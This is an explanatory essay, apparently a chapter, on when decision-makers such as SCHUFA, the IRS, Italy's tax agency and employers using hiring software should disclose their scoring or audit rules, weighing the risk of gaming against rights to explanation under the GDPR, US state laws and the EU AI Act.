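SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has data on about 68 million people and for years kept its scoring formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated the formula and its weights as trade secrets that took precedence over the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025). In 2022 SCHUFA launched an online simulator that asked about only seven of 17 possible factors (Basic Thinking, 2022).

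On 21 October 2026 the same court took a different view of SCHUFA's explanations. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) recounts the case of a man who received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. The letter listed the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year and rated each type of data on a scale of plus and minus signs. For enquiries from one bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why.

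The court sent the case back to a lower court, partly because the man's requests were too vague. But it held that if he was entitled to an explanation, this letter wasn't good enough. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted the types of data, and why the scores varied so much. He would be entitled to that only if a company had relied heavily on the score in a decision that harmed him. Because applicants can't see how a bank makes its decisions, the court will presume that the bank relied heavily on the score if SCHUFA sent it one and a refusal followed soon afterwards, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

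Pfitzer also reports that the court found no right under European data protection law to be told how scientifically reliable the scoring model is. An applicant can therefore learn how SCHUFA used her bills without learning how often its predictions are wrong.

By the time of the ruling, SCHUFA had already gone further than the court required. It launched a new score in March 2026, and SCHUFA describes it as a sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that people can calculate it themselves. The score that SCHUFA used to show consumers wasn't even the one that companies saw, according to BIIA (2025), a business information association. People and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA publishes these points for the age of a person's oldest credit card:

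| Oldest credit card | Points |
|---|---|
| No credit card | 24 |
| Less than six months old | 0 |
| Six months | 14 |
| One year | 23 |
| Five years | 59 |
| Ten years | 74 |
| Fifteen years or more | 81 |

Someone who gets her first card immediately loses 24 points, and a year later she is still one point worse off than if she had never got it. With the table, she can see that she should apply for a mortgage before getting the card. She may also see a way to game the score. If she already has a three-month-old card, cancelling it would seem to restore the 24 points, unless SCHUFA treats former cardholders differently. But she can't get the points for a 15-year-old card without holding one that long.

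SCHUFA has also changed how it treats comparison shopping. According to PwC Legal, it now counts enquiries made within 28 days as one, so someone who asks several banks for a quote no longer loses points for each of them. This makes the advice implied by the score more sensible, which matters more once people can read the score.

The new score is in use, but many lenders haven't adopted it. SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026, and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. SCHUFA also has other scores. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found further models, including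 one for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected their criticism (dpa-AFX, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). A person can therefore add up her published score correctly without knowing which score her bank used.

There is little evidence on the effects of publication. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man had more than 300,000 euros in readily available funds and no debts, but a score of only 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. Some said they now felt forced to consider their score when making such choices. SCHUFA would correct its record of how long one man had lived at his address only if he paid for an official certificate.

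The federation selected striking cases, so they can't show how common these problems are. They also don't show whether Germans now pay more bills on time, or whether the score predicts default less accurately than a secret one. Researchers could measure both by comparing borrowers at companies that switched early with similar borrowers at companies that switched later.

In the complaints, people argue about the criteria themselves. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" An applicant who knew only that SCHUFA considered "general data" about her would have had less to object to.

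### Which proxies a lender can publish

Whether a proxy is safe to publish depends on the easiest way to change it. FICO publishes similar weights for payment history and amounts owed, but a low card balance is much easier to fake than two years of payments.

| Proxy | Cheapest way to change it | What a lender could disclose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bills paid on time over two years | Pay them | The factor and its weight |
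| Age of oldest account | Wait, or rent a place on a stranger's account | The factor and its weight, but not how it detects rented accounts |
| Card balance on one day | Borrow money for a week | The advice to keep debts low, but not the date or the threshold |
| Income entered by a loan officer | Type in a different number | The factor and its weight, if the lender checks payslips before anyone sees the score |
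| Signs of a rented account | Arrange the purchase differently | Only that it checks for rented accounts |

A lender can sometimes make a proxy safer to disclose by changing how it is measured. FICO 10T, a version of the score released in 2020, uses the history of a person's balances over about two years as well as the latest one. Someone who lowers her balance for a week changes only a small part of that history, so she has to keep her debts low for much longer to look like a person with little debt. A lender that used this kind of measure instead of a single day's balance could publish much more about it.

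A lender that keeps a threshold secret should still explain a refusal. It could tell the applicant that her card balance was too high and show her the balance it used, so that she can check it. It could give the exact limit to an auditor instead. The European ruling might require it to tell her more.

A proxy can be safe to publish because applicants can't fake it, yet still be a bad proxy for risk. A 22-year-old quoted by vzbv complained that the new score treated ordinary facts about being young as signs of risk. He can't fake having a 15-year-old credit card, but he can use SCHUFA's table to argue that having one should earn fewer points.

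## What happens when tax authorities and inspectors reveal whom they will check?

A lender scores everyone who applies, but a tax authority can look closely at only a small share of returns. The authority publishes the tax law, which is a conduct rule, but usually hides the decision rule it uses to choose returns for audit. People don't need to know the decision rule to pay the right amount of tax, but if they knew it, they could work out where to cheat with the least risk of being caught.

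### The score that picks American tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has scored returns since 1969 with a formula called DIF, short for discriminant function. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS itself, describes the formula in outline. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), it depends on a programme of research audits. The IRS builds and uses it roughly as follows:

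1. It audits a representative sample of returns, including some that nobody suspects.
2. Statisticians compare the returns that auditors had to correct with those they left alone, and find the combination of entries that best separates the two groups.
3. A computer applies this formula to newly filed returns. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile.
4. The highest-scoring returns go first to a screening stage, which picks out the entries an auditor should look at.

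Suppose 60% of self-employed people in the sample with car expenses worth more than half their income needed a correction, compared with 15% of everyone else. The formula would then add points for such a claim. A taxpayer who knew this could move part of a false claim from "car" to "other expenses", which would make her return look more ordinary without changing the amount she cheated by.

Most people with a high score are not audited. In the 2013 fiscal year, the IRS selected about 77,500 (5%) of the roughly 1.6 million returns flagged by its main method for choosing small businesses and self-employed people for in-person audits. These figures come from *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS also finds cases through tips, other computer filters and audits of related taxpayers. In the 2023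 fiscal year, DIF scores led to about 29% of the completed in-person audits in the division that covers small businesses.

### Secrecy with no end date

Section 6103(b)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code allows the IRS to withhold "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination" if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair the assessment, collection or enforcement of taxes. The same rule covers the data used to set those standards, such as the results of research audits.

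Congress added this protection in response to a long fight over IRS records. *Can Transparency Hurt?* (Tan and Yim, 2011) recounts that Susan Long and her husband began suing the agency in 1972. They first won a ruling that the IRS couldn't withhold its basic operating manual or statistics such as audit rates for each income group. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Long v. U.S.*, Congress passed the amendment in the Economic Recovery Tax Act while courts were still deciding whether the government had to release further data.

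The words "used or to be used" cover past formulas as well as current ones. A tax authority could publish its formula after finishing that year's audits, much as the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after a delay, but American law doesn't require this. The IRS has some reason to resist, because people may be able to learn a good deal about a new formula from the one it replaced.

A taxpayer can't find out her own DIF score. In a released email (IRS, 2019), an agency lawyer advised that the score counts as a selection standard and that the agency would withhold it. The email doesn't discuss whether disclosing one score would seriously impair enforcement. Unlike a refused borrower, who can get the main reasons for the decision, a taxpayer facing an audit learns which entries the auditor questions but not why the IRS chose her return.

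The case for secrecy is stronger here than for a borrower's payment record, because a taxpayer can change a deduction in seconds. But the law protects any selection standard that meets the Secretary's condition, not only proxies that are easy to fake.

### What outside reviewers found

TIGTA saw details of the selection software that taxpayers can't see, and it blacked out many of them before publishing its report. The public version still explains the general idea. For returns that DIF has selected, a newer AI model predicts what each line should contain, given the rest of the return, and sends the auditor the three most suspicious issues. The auditor is free to ignore them. If the model predicted that a plumber would claim $3,000 for his van and he claimed $9,000, the van would probably be one of the three issues.

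TIGTA also found that the IRS had tested some of its AI models before using them but had no adequate process for checking whether, once in use, they did better than the methods they replaced. In a pilot of another model, for choosing individual returns to audit, audits brought in more tax per hour of work, but more of them ended with no change to the return. The IRS hadn't decided whether to use it. The agency had used a third model to pick 82 very large partnerships for audit, with average assets of more than $10 billion, but none of those audits had produced results yet.

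The share of audits that lead to no change in the return is a rough error rate for the selection rule, since auditors can also miss something. An earlier TIGTA review found that nearly half the audits of corporate returns chosen by an older formula between 2015 and 2018 led to no change. That figure is of little use to an evader, but the public can learn from it that the formula selected many returns that auditors left unchanged.

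The second outside reviewer, GAO, counted 126 active AI uses in the IRS's internal list in June 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The IRS treated 65 as too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, and could make the other 61 public. In a supplement, GAO (2026) gave details of 57 uses. Across the whole list, 43 uses concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of these were already in operation.

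GAO could examine the full list, but the list had gaps, and outside reviewers can inspect a secret rule only if they know it exists. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the tool would benefit the agency. The list also omitted several AI tools for helping build criminal cases that officials said they had contracted for. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025.

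They also need records of how the agency used it. In 2015, GAO found that for the main type of in-person audit, a manager who decided not to pursue a return had to stamp the file but didn't have to write down a reason. If the manager didn't, a later reviewer can't recover it. The IRS also hadn't defined "fairness", although its mission was to treat taxpayers fairly, and staff defined it differently. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a similar problem with the models that choose returns for the research audits, which supply the data for DIF.

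### Italy tells firms how much it expects them to declare

Italy took the opposite approach with its Sector Studies, which began in 1998 and covered self-employed people and firms with revenues of up to 5.2 million euros. For each line of business, the tax agency used past declarations to estimate how much a firm should earn given its number of staff, costs and size of premises. It called this amount presumed revenue. A firm that declared at least that much was exempt from audits based on the Sector Studies, though the agency could still audit it for other reasons.

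The estimate resembles the expected amounts that the American software calculates, but Italy showed it to taxpayers before they filed. Each year between February and May, the agency released free software called Gerico. A baker, for example, could enter details of the previous year's business, see her presumed revenue, and change what she planned to declare before the deadline in summer or early autumn.

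By then, she could no longer change how much bread she baked that tax year. Disclosure this late would do little to help a lender that wanted safer borrowers, but the Italian agency wanted honest reporting, and people could still report honestly. The best time to disclose therefore depends on which behaviour the decision-maker wants to change.

### Who declares more and who declares less

*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) models a firm that knows its true revenue and decides how much to hide. Hiding revenue saves tax but takes effort, which rises steeply with the amount hidden. If an audit uncovers the hidden revenue, the firm pays the tax plus a fine.

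Suppose three bakeries each have a presumed revenue of 100,000 euros. The tax rate is 25%, and the fine equals the evaded tax. Each hidden euro saves a bakery 25 cents in tax but costs it 50 cents in tax and fine if the agency finds it. Hiding a euro therefore gains the bakery 20 cents on average at a 10% risk of audit, and 15 cents at a 20% risk. Hiding money also takes effort, so suppose a bakery would hide 8,000 euros at a 10% risk, 7,000 at 15% and 6,000 at 20%.

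If the threshold is secret, all three think their risk is 15%. Once they know the threshold, they face a 20% risk below it and a 10% risk at or above it.

| True revenue | Declared if the threshold is secret | Declared if the threshold is known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 88,000 | 89,000 | +1,000 |
| 104,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 | +3,000 |
| 115,000 | 108,000 | 107,000 | −1,000 |

The third bakery learns that it is less likely to be checked than it thought and hides more, while the first learns that it is more likely to be checked and hides less. The second could hide 6,000 euros at the higher risk of a check, but it does better to hide 4,000 and declare exactly 100,000, which halves that risk. Other bakeries in its position would declare up to 4,300 euros more. Disclosure therefore brings in more revenue overall if enough firms are close enough to the threshold to raise their declarations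 to it, and if those that learn they are less likely to be checked don't hide too much more.

This is partly gaming and partly improvement, because the second bakery becomes more honest but stops at the number the agency has given it. The system can also disadvantage honest firms. If the first bakery had declared all of its 95,000 euros, it would still have been below its presumed revenue and faced the higher risk. It could have avoided that risk only by paying tax on money it never earned. Di Gregorio and Paradisi assume that firms don't do this and cite evidence that over-reporting is rare in Italy.

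A similar policy for deductions would need care. If the IRS told plumbers that it expected them to claim $3,000 for their vans, a plumber who had spent only $1,000 might feel safe claiming the full $3,000.

### The spike at the threshold

The researchers had 26.6 million Sector Studies files from 2007 to 2016, each giving a firm's declared revenue and its threshold. They grouped the files by the gap between the two, in steps of one percentage point, and found a huge spike in the number of files at the threshold.

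To measure it, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of files in each slice, leaving out the slices around the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms would have declared each amount if they had all faced the low risk. At the threshold, the number of extra files was about 9.6 times the number the curve predicted for a single slice.

Several findings suggest that firms were changing their declarations rather than their actual sales. The spike was very narrow, even though owners learned the threshold only after the year had ended. It also didn't grow in the years after the agency updated a formula, though one would expect it to if owners were learning to plan their sales around the new formula. The spike was larger in trades that sell directly to consumers, where fewer records exist to contradict a false declaration, and in places with more tax evasion by other measures.

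Di Gregorio and Paradisi then estimated what personal income taxpayers would have declared between 2007 and 2010 if the threshold had been secret. Taxpayers behaved as if the risk of an audit was 15.6% below the threshold and 10.8% above it. According to official figures, the actual risks were about 10.5% and 7.1%, so taxpayers apparently overestimated both.

Disclosure raised average declared revenue by 7.7% compared with a secret system in which every firm expected the lower risk, and by 6.3% compared with one in which every firm expected the higher risk. Some firms felt safer and declared less, but this cancelled at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers explain this by the large number of firms that moved up to the threshold and a seemingly weak response to small changes in tax rates or risk. Nobody observed the secret system, so its results come from the model and depend on assumptions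 about how firms decide what to hide.

### A wider gap from 2011

A firm that declares higher revenue doesn't necessarily pay more tax, because it can also claim higher costs. The researchers therefore studied a reform that Italy phased in across sectors from 2011. Firms that reached their threshold and met some accounting standards got protection from more kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government also promised to check firms that didn't qualify more closely.

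In the sectors that joined, firms that had declared less than their presumed revenue declared more relative to it, and many that had declared more moved down towards it. Declared revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year than in sectors that hadn't yet joined, and 20.4% higher by the sixth. Firms also reported higher costs, but costs rose by less than revenue, so reported profits were 16.2% higher on average over the six years. The formula may have discouraged firms from overstating their costs, because a firm that reported higher costs also had a higher presumed revenue.

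A later version of the research, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024), drops the estimate of 6.3% to 7.7% and uses the reform to compare disclosure with secrecy. It shows that, under certain conditions, each widening of the gap in audit risk affects declarations less than the one before. The reform widened an existing gap and declarations still rose, so under those conditions the earlier step, from no gap to the original one, must have raised them too.

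The argument holds if the agency audits few firms, if the reform did more to protect firms above the threshold than to threaten those below it, and if evasion is small compared with the normal variation in revenue. These conditions seem plausible for small Italian firms, but the researchers can't observe true revenue, so they can't check the last one directly. Their data on the reform also cover only firms that filed every year, which tended to be larger and more compliant than average.

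Di Gregorio and colleagues compare a disclosed threshold with a secret rule under which every firm in a group has the same chance of an audit. The IRS instead uses a secret score, DIF, to find the most suspicious returns, so it should collect more from each audit than it would by choosing at random. Di Gregorio and colleagues also leave out the money that audits bring in, because they consider it negligible for small firms. Their results therefore support telling a small business how much the agency expects it to declare, but they don't show that a disclosed threshold would do better than a secret score.

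### Spanish firms stay small on paper

Spain's tax agency has a special unit that monitors companies with revenues above 6 million euros. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that an unusually large number of companies reported revenues just below that threshold to avoid the unit. The effect was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, which suggests that companies worried more about the unit when it had more records to check.

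An Italian firm just below its threshold could reduce its risk by declaring more, while a Spanish firm just above 6 million euros could do so by declaring less. The Spanish threshold was the same for every company, and companies knew it during the year, so they could delay a sale until January as well as hide one. The Italian threshold depended on each firm's details, and firms learned it only after the year ended.

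A tax authority that has to monitor large companies more closely can't reverse the direction of its threshold. But it could increase monitoring gradually between, say, 4 and 8 million euros, so that a company would gain little by declaring slightly less, as with the scholarship fund's table of odds.

### Testing disclosure in the laboratory

Tan and Yim tested the IRS's fear that taxpayers would cheat more if they knew how it chose which returns to audit. In each round, participants in groups of eight received either 25 or 10 euros and reported a high or low income to a computer. The tax was 12.50 euros on a high report and 2.50 on a low one, so someone with 25 euros could save 10 by lying. The computer audited only low reports.

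Some participants knew only the average chance of an audit. Others knew the full rule, under which the computer could audit a fixed number of low reports. If that number were two and only two people reported a low income, the computer would audit both. If all eight did, each would have a one-in-four chance of an audit.

| What participants knew | Chance of a high income | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
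| The average chance of an audit | 50% | 39% |
| The full rule | 50% | 43% |
| The full rule | 90% | 66% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so Tan and Yim found no sign that disclosure harmed compliance. They also argue from the third group that disclosure can increase honesty. This is less convincing, because they had no group with a 90% chance of a high income that knew only the average, so the extra honesty may have come from the change in incomes.

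The first two groups also faced different audit rules, so the experiment didn't compare the same rule with and without secrecy. Under the disclosed rule, people could exploit only the number of others who might lie. The IRS worries that taxpayers will learn which entries look suspicious, but participants in this experiment had only one thing to report.

People can also learn about a rule by being audited. Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, compared several rules for choosing whom to audit in a laboratory in Vienna. When the computer chose people at random with the same known probability in every round, those it had just audited wrongly thought another audit was less likely and reported less income. When it targeted the people who reported the least honestly, those it audited concluded that others were more honest than they had thought, and then reported more income.

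This second rule has no fixed safe point. Someone who learns that the computer audits the worst reporters has to report better than others who are trying to do the same, whereas an Italian baker who reaches 100,000 euros can stop there. However, Kasper and Rablen studied what people learned from an audit and didn't test whether announcing the rule beforehand would have worked as well. A tax authority with millions of taxpayers also audits few of them, so most would have little chance to learn from an audit.

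### Clean air every sixth day

Some regulators announce when they will check. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure particles in the air only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. A six-day cycle covers every day of the week in turn, but anyone can see from the schedule which five days out of six those stations won't measure.

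In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite readings, which also cover unmonitored days, and found that the air around these stations was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. Polluters seem to have cut their emissions briefly for the measurement, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to organise the cuts.

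If pollution is 1.6% lower on the one day in six when it is measured, the official average understates the true average by about 1.3%. This gap is small for a typical area, but it could matter in a city close to the pollution limit. On the other five days, residents get no benefit from the cuts.

Lazear showed that announcing checks can work better than keeping them secret when there are few of them, but a regulator that wants clean air all year gains little from clean air on one day in six. It could keep the emission limits public and the measurement dates secret. Factories would still have fair notice, because they don't need to know the dates to know how much they may emit.

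Hiding the dates from factories wouldn't be enough, however, because state and local agencies run the stations and have to load the filters. A city that might be penalised for dirty air could still learn the dates from its own staff. Measuring the air every day avoids this problem and lets the regulator publish the whole schedule.

### Chilean officials avoid the purchases that auditors check most

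Auditors can also distort behaviour by revealing what they look for. Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an auction, in which suppliers compete, or, in some circumstances, directly from a supplier. Auctions are supposed to make favouritism harder, so the law regulates them in more detail.

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz studied audits of public purchases in *Can Audits Backfire?* (2017). The national comptroller used a scoring rule to decide which public bodies to audit, and an audit became more likely above certain cutoff scores. The researchers compared otherwise similar bodies just above and just below these cutoffs. Audits led public bodies to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts. Fewer suppliers competed, and existing suppliers became more likely to win.

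The researchers then found that auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct purchase, and detected more violations in auctions. An official who had been through an audit could reasonably conclude that an auction was more likely to get her into trouble, even if it was the better way to buy. Direct contracting was safer for her because it had fewer steps that she could get wrong.

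The study measures the effect of being audited, so it doesn't show what would happen if the comptroller published its checklist. Publication might teach the same lesson to bodies that had never been audited. But it would also let suppliers and journalists see that the checklist penalised the more competitive method. Keeping the checklist secret wouldn't stop officials from telling each other what they had learned from an audit.

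The comptroller could instead change what it checks. If auditors first checked whether officials should have held an auction, and treated an unjustified direct contract as more serious than a missing form, officials would no longer be safer avoiding auctions. The comptroller could then announce this rule in advance, because the easiest way to prepare for the audit would be to hold the auction.

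## What must be disclosed by law, when, and who judges a claim to secrecy?

A tax authority can usually decide how much to reveal about whom it checks. Employers, lenders and universities that use software to score people have less freedom, because several laws require them to explain something before or after the decision. As of December 2026, the EU's data protection law and New York City's law on hiring software are in force. California's and Colorado's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet.

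### What people must learn beforehand

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that lets a computer make significant decisions about people on its own must tell them so, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. If it collects the data directly from the person, it must do this at the time. If it gets the data elsewhere, it has at most a month, and less if it contacts the person or passes the data on sooner.

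The GDPR ties the deadline for notice to the collection of data, so people may learn what counts only after most of their relevant behaviour is over. A loan applicant, for example, gets the notice when she fills in the form, too late to improve her payment record.

New York City passed its law in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to choose among candidates must tell those who live in the city that it will do so at least ten business days beforehand, which gives them time to rewrite a CV but not to gain much experience. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the software will assess, and let candidates ask for an accommodation or another selection process. Employers must also publish the types and sources of the software's data, or supply them within 30 days of a written request. They don't have to disclose weights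 or cutoffs.

Few employers seem to publish these notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers' websites. The students found 13 notices and 18 bias audits, which the law also requires. The other employers may not have broken the law, since it covers only software that carries a lot of weight in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does.

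In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years. A candidate who never gets a notice may not know that software assessed her, so she has little reason to complain.

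California's rules require more detail. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that a business must give its notice no later than when it collects the personal information. The business must explain which categories of information affect the software's output, what kind of output it produces, and whether anything else counts in the decision. It must also describe any human's role and how the business would decide if the person opted out of the software.

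A business can avoid these duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt most small businesses. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human, or if it uses the software only to assess candidates' ability and the software does this without unlawful discrimination.

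Colorado's law covers more organisations and more kinds of software, including tools that only guide or assist a human. But as Zweifel-Keegan explains, organisations only have to disclose in advance that they use such software and how to find out more, and a prominent link or public notice is enough.

### What they can find out afterwards

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask for the same kind of information at any time, including after a refusal. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. In the case of the Austrian phone contract, the EU's top court ruled that the answer must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

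Before that ruling, Dexe and colleagues recruited customers of 26 insurers in five European countries to ask how the companies had set their premiums. Many replies were incomplete, and in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022) the researchers pointed out that translations of the GDPR differ enough to support different readings of what insurers must tell customers. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but Kowalski reported in *AI Act* in August 2026 that the proposal was still before the European Parliament.

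A Californian will also be able to ask about her own case. The business must tell her how the software processed her information, what output it produced, and how the business used that output. It has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs an extension.

Colorado requires organisations to give the main explanation without being asked, but only to people who receive an adverse decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the state Senate amended it on 6 May, requires an organisation to describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The organisation must also explain how the person can find out the software's name and the types and sources of data it used. The person can correct factual errors in their data, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

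The bill requires the human reviewer to know the principal factors behind the software's output, but it doesn't require the organisation to tell the applicant what they were. She may learn that the software used her employment history but not that a gap of more than six months counted against her, so she wouldn't know to tell the reviewer that she had spent that time in hospital.

The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The privacy group EPIC criticises the new law in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* for exempting many industries that are likely to use such software and for not letting individuals sue.

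Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 most offenders get 60 days to fix the problem first (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October and said that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this promise wouldn't bind anyone and asked for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

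### A European right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it based on a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help, which the GDPR's rules often do not cover. It sets no deadline for the answer.

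Most of the Act, including Article 86, formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July and postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them now applies from the same date.

If a bank refuses someone a loan this month, she could argue that she already has a right to an explanation, because the amendment didn't postpone Article 86. The bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amendment doesn't seem to settle who is right.

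She may have to wait even longer if the bank uses old software. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly later. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private bank could keep using the same scoring software for years without owing her an explanation under the Act. She would still have her rights under the GDPR if the software effectively made the decision.

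Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national regulators. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several countries still hadn't appointed the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

### Reasons the law accepts for secrecy

| Law | What the organisation may withhold | Who can review its claim |
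|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Trade secrets, if disclosure would harm others' rights, but not the whole answer | A data protection authority or court |
| New York City | Information whose release would break another law or interfere with a criminal investigation | City enforcement officials |
| California | Trade secrets, and details that would weaken security, safety or the fight against fraud | The state's privacy agency or attorney general |
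| Colorado | Trade secrets, and details that would compromise legally required fraud prevention | The attorney general |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Whatever other EU or national law exempts | A regulator or court |

None of these laws has a general exception for criteria that people could game. The GDPR comes closest, since an organisation that got a person's data from another source can omit parts of its notice to that person if including them would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. For example, a bank investigating money laundering doesn't have to warn the suspect. Many countries also have special rules for tax authorities, such as the American law that protects audit formulas from disclosure.

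The fraud exceptions don't fit ordinary gaming well. The loan applicant who borrows from her brother for a week hasn't lied, so telling her about the 30% limit would hardly compromise a fraud-prevention programme. A lender that wants to hide the limit is more likely to call its formula a trade secret, as SCHUFA did even though it feared manipulation. The applicant's lawyer may then end up arguing about whether disclosure would help competitors, when the lender's actual worry is that applicants would game the limit.

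The American laws also let the organisation decide first what is secret. In Colorado, it has to tell the applicant that it has withheld a trade secret, but she can't challenge the secrecy claim in court under this law and has to rely on the attorney general to investigate.

### The principal-agent test

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of a principal who can't fully see what the agent does. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg treat decision-makers as agents of the public. An employer that buys cheap, biased software saves money, while the suitable candidates it turns away bear much of the harm. If outsiders can't see the criteria, the employer can keep the savings and say it is preventing gaming, whether or not that is true.

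Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers shouldn't have the final say over what they keep secret. In one of their examples, New York's school lottery, officials said they withheld details partly to prevent people from gaming it.

Their test works roughly like this:

1. The decision-maker discloses its error rates and the distribution of outcomes across groups. People can't use these figures to game the decision, and rivals can't use them to copy the system.
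2. If the errors fall much more heavily on some groups, or mostly go in one direction, a *rebuttable presumption* arises that the decision-maker must disclose more. It can defeat the presumption with a good explanation, but it carries the burden of proof.
3. A claim about gaming has to meet the conditions from their earlier work, so people must be able to change a loose proxy cheaply without becoming more deserving.
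4. A claim about trade secrets has to show that rivals could otherwise copy the system before its maker had recovered the cost of developing it.
5. If a claim succeeds, the decision-maker withholds that item from the audience that could misuse it, and may still have to show it to an auditor or court.

### One employer's claim

Suppose a retailer uses software to decide which applicants for store manager to interview. The retailer says applicants would game the criteria if it disclosed them, and the software's vendor says the criteria are a trade secret.

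The software selects 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants. To find out whom it wrongly rejects, the retailer also interviews 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women, chosen at random. The interviewers don't know whom the software rejected. They consider 10 of these men and 30 of these women suitable, which suggests that about 50 of the 500 rejected men and 210 of the 700 rejected women were suitable.

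| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for interview | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Suitable but rejected | 50 of 400 | 210 of 450 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 150 of 600 | 60 of 550 |

The software misses almost half of the suitable women but only one in eight of the suitable men. No applicant could improve their chances by reading this table, so the retailer can publish it. Under the test, the retailer must now explain the gap or disclose more.

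The retailer replies that the software favors people with unbroken work histories because they stay in the job longer. That could be a good reason, but the retailer has to support it with evidence. If its records show that managers with career breaks stay just as long, the presumption stands, and a regulator can ask for the criteria and consider each one separately.

| Criterion | Is gaming a serious risk? | Who should see it |
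|---|---|---|
| Unbroken work history | No, because an applicant can't undo two years at home with a child, and the retailer can check her dates | Applicants and the public |
| Certain phrases in the CV | Yes, because anyone can paste them in and they don't make her a better manager | An outside auditor |
| A timed exercise in planning stock | Not for the topic, since practice would help her in the job, but yes for the exact questions | Applicants see the topic, and the auditor sees the questions |

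The retailer's claim about gaming is therefore right for the phrases and the exact questions, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest.

The trade-secret claim depends on who paid for the software. If the retailer had commissioned it, the fee would normally have covered the cost of development. Cofone and Strandburg consider the claim more plausible for ready-made software like this, which its maker has to sell to many customers to recover its costs. Even then, they argue, the maker can ordinarily describe its training data and main design choices without discouraging innovation. The regulator could allow only an expert who has promised confidentiality to see the code.

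They also point out that trade-secret law normally lets rivals take a product apart to work out how it was made. Rivals can't easily do this with scoring software that customers use only internally, so a secret formula may stay secret long after its maker has recovered its investment.

### Problems with the test

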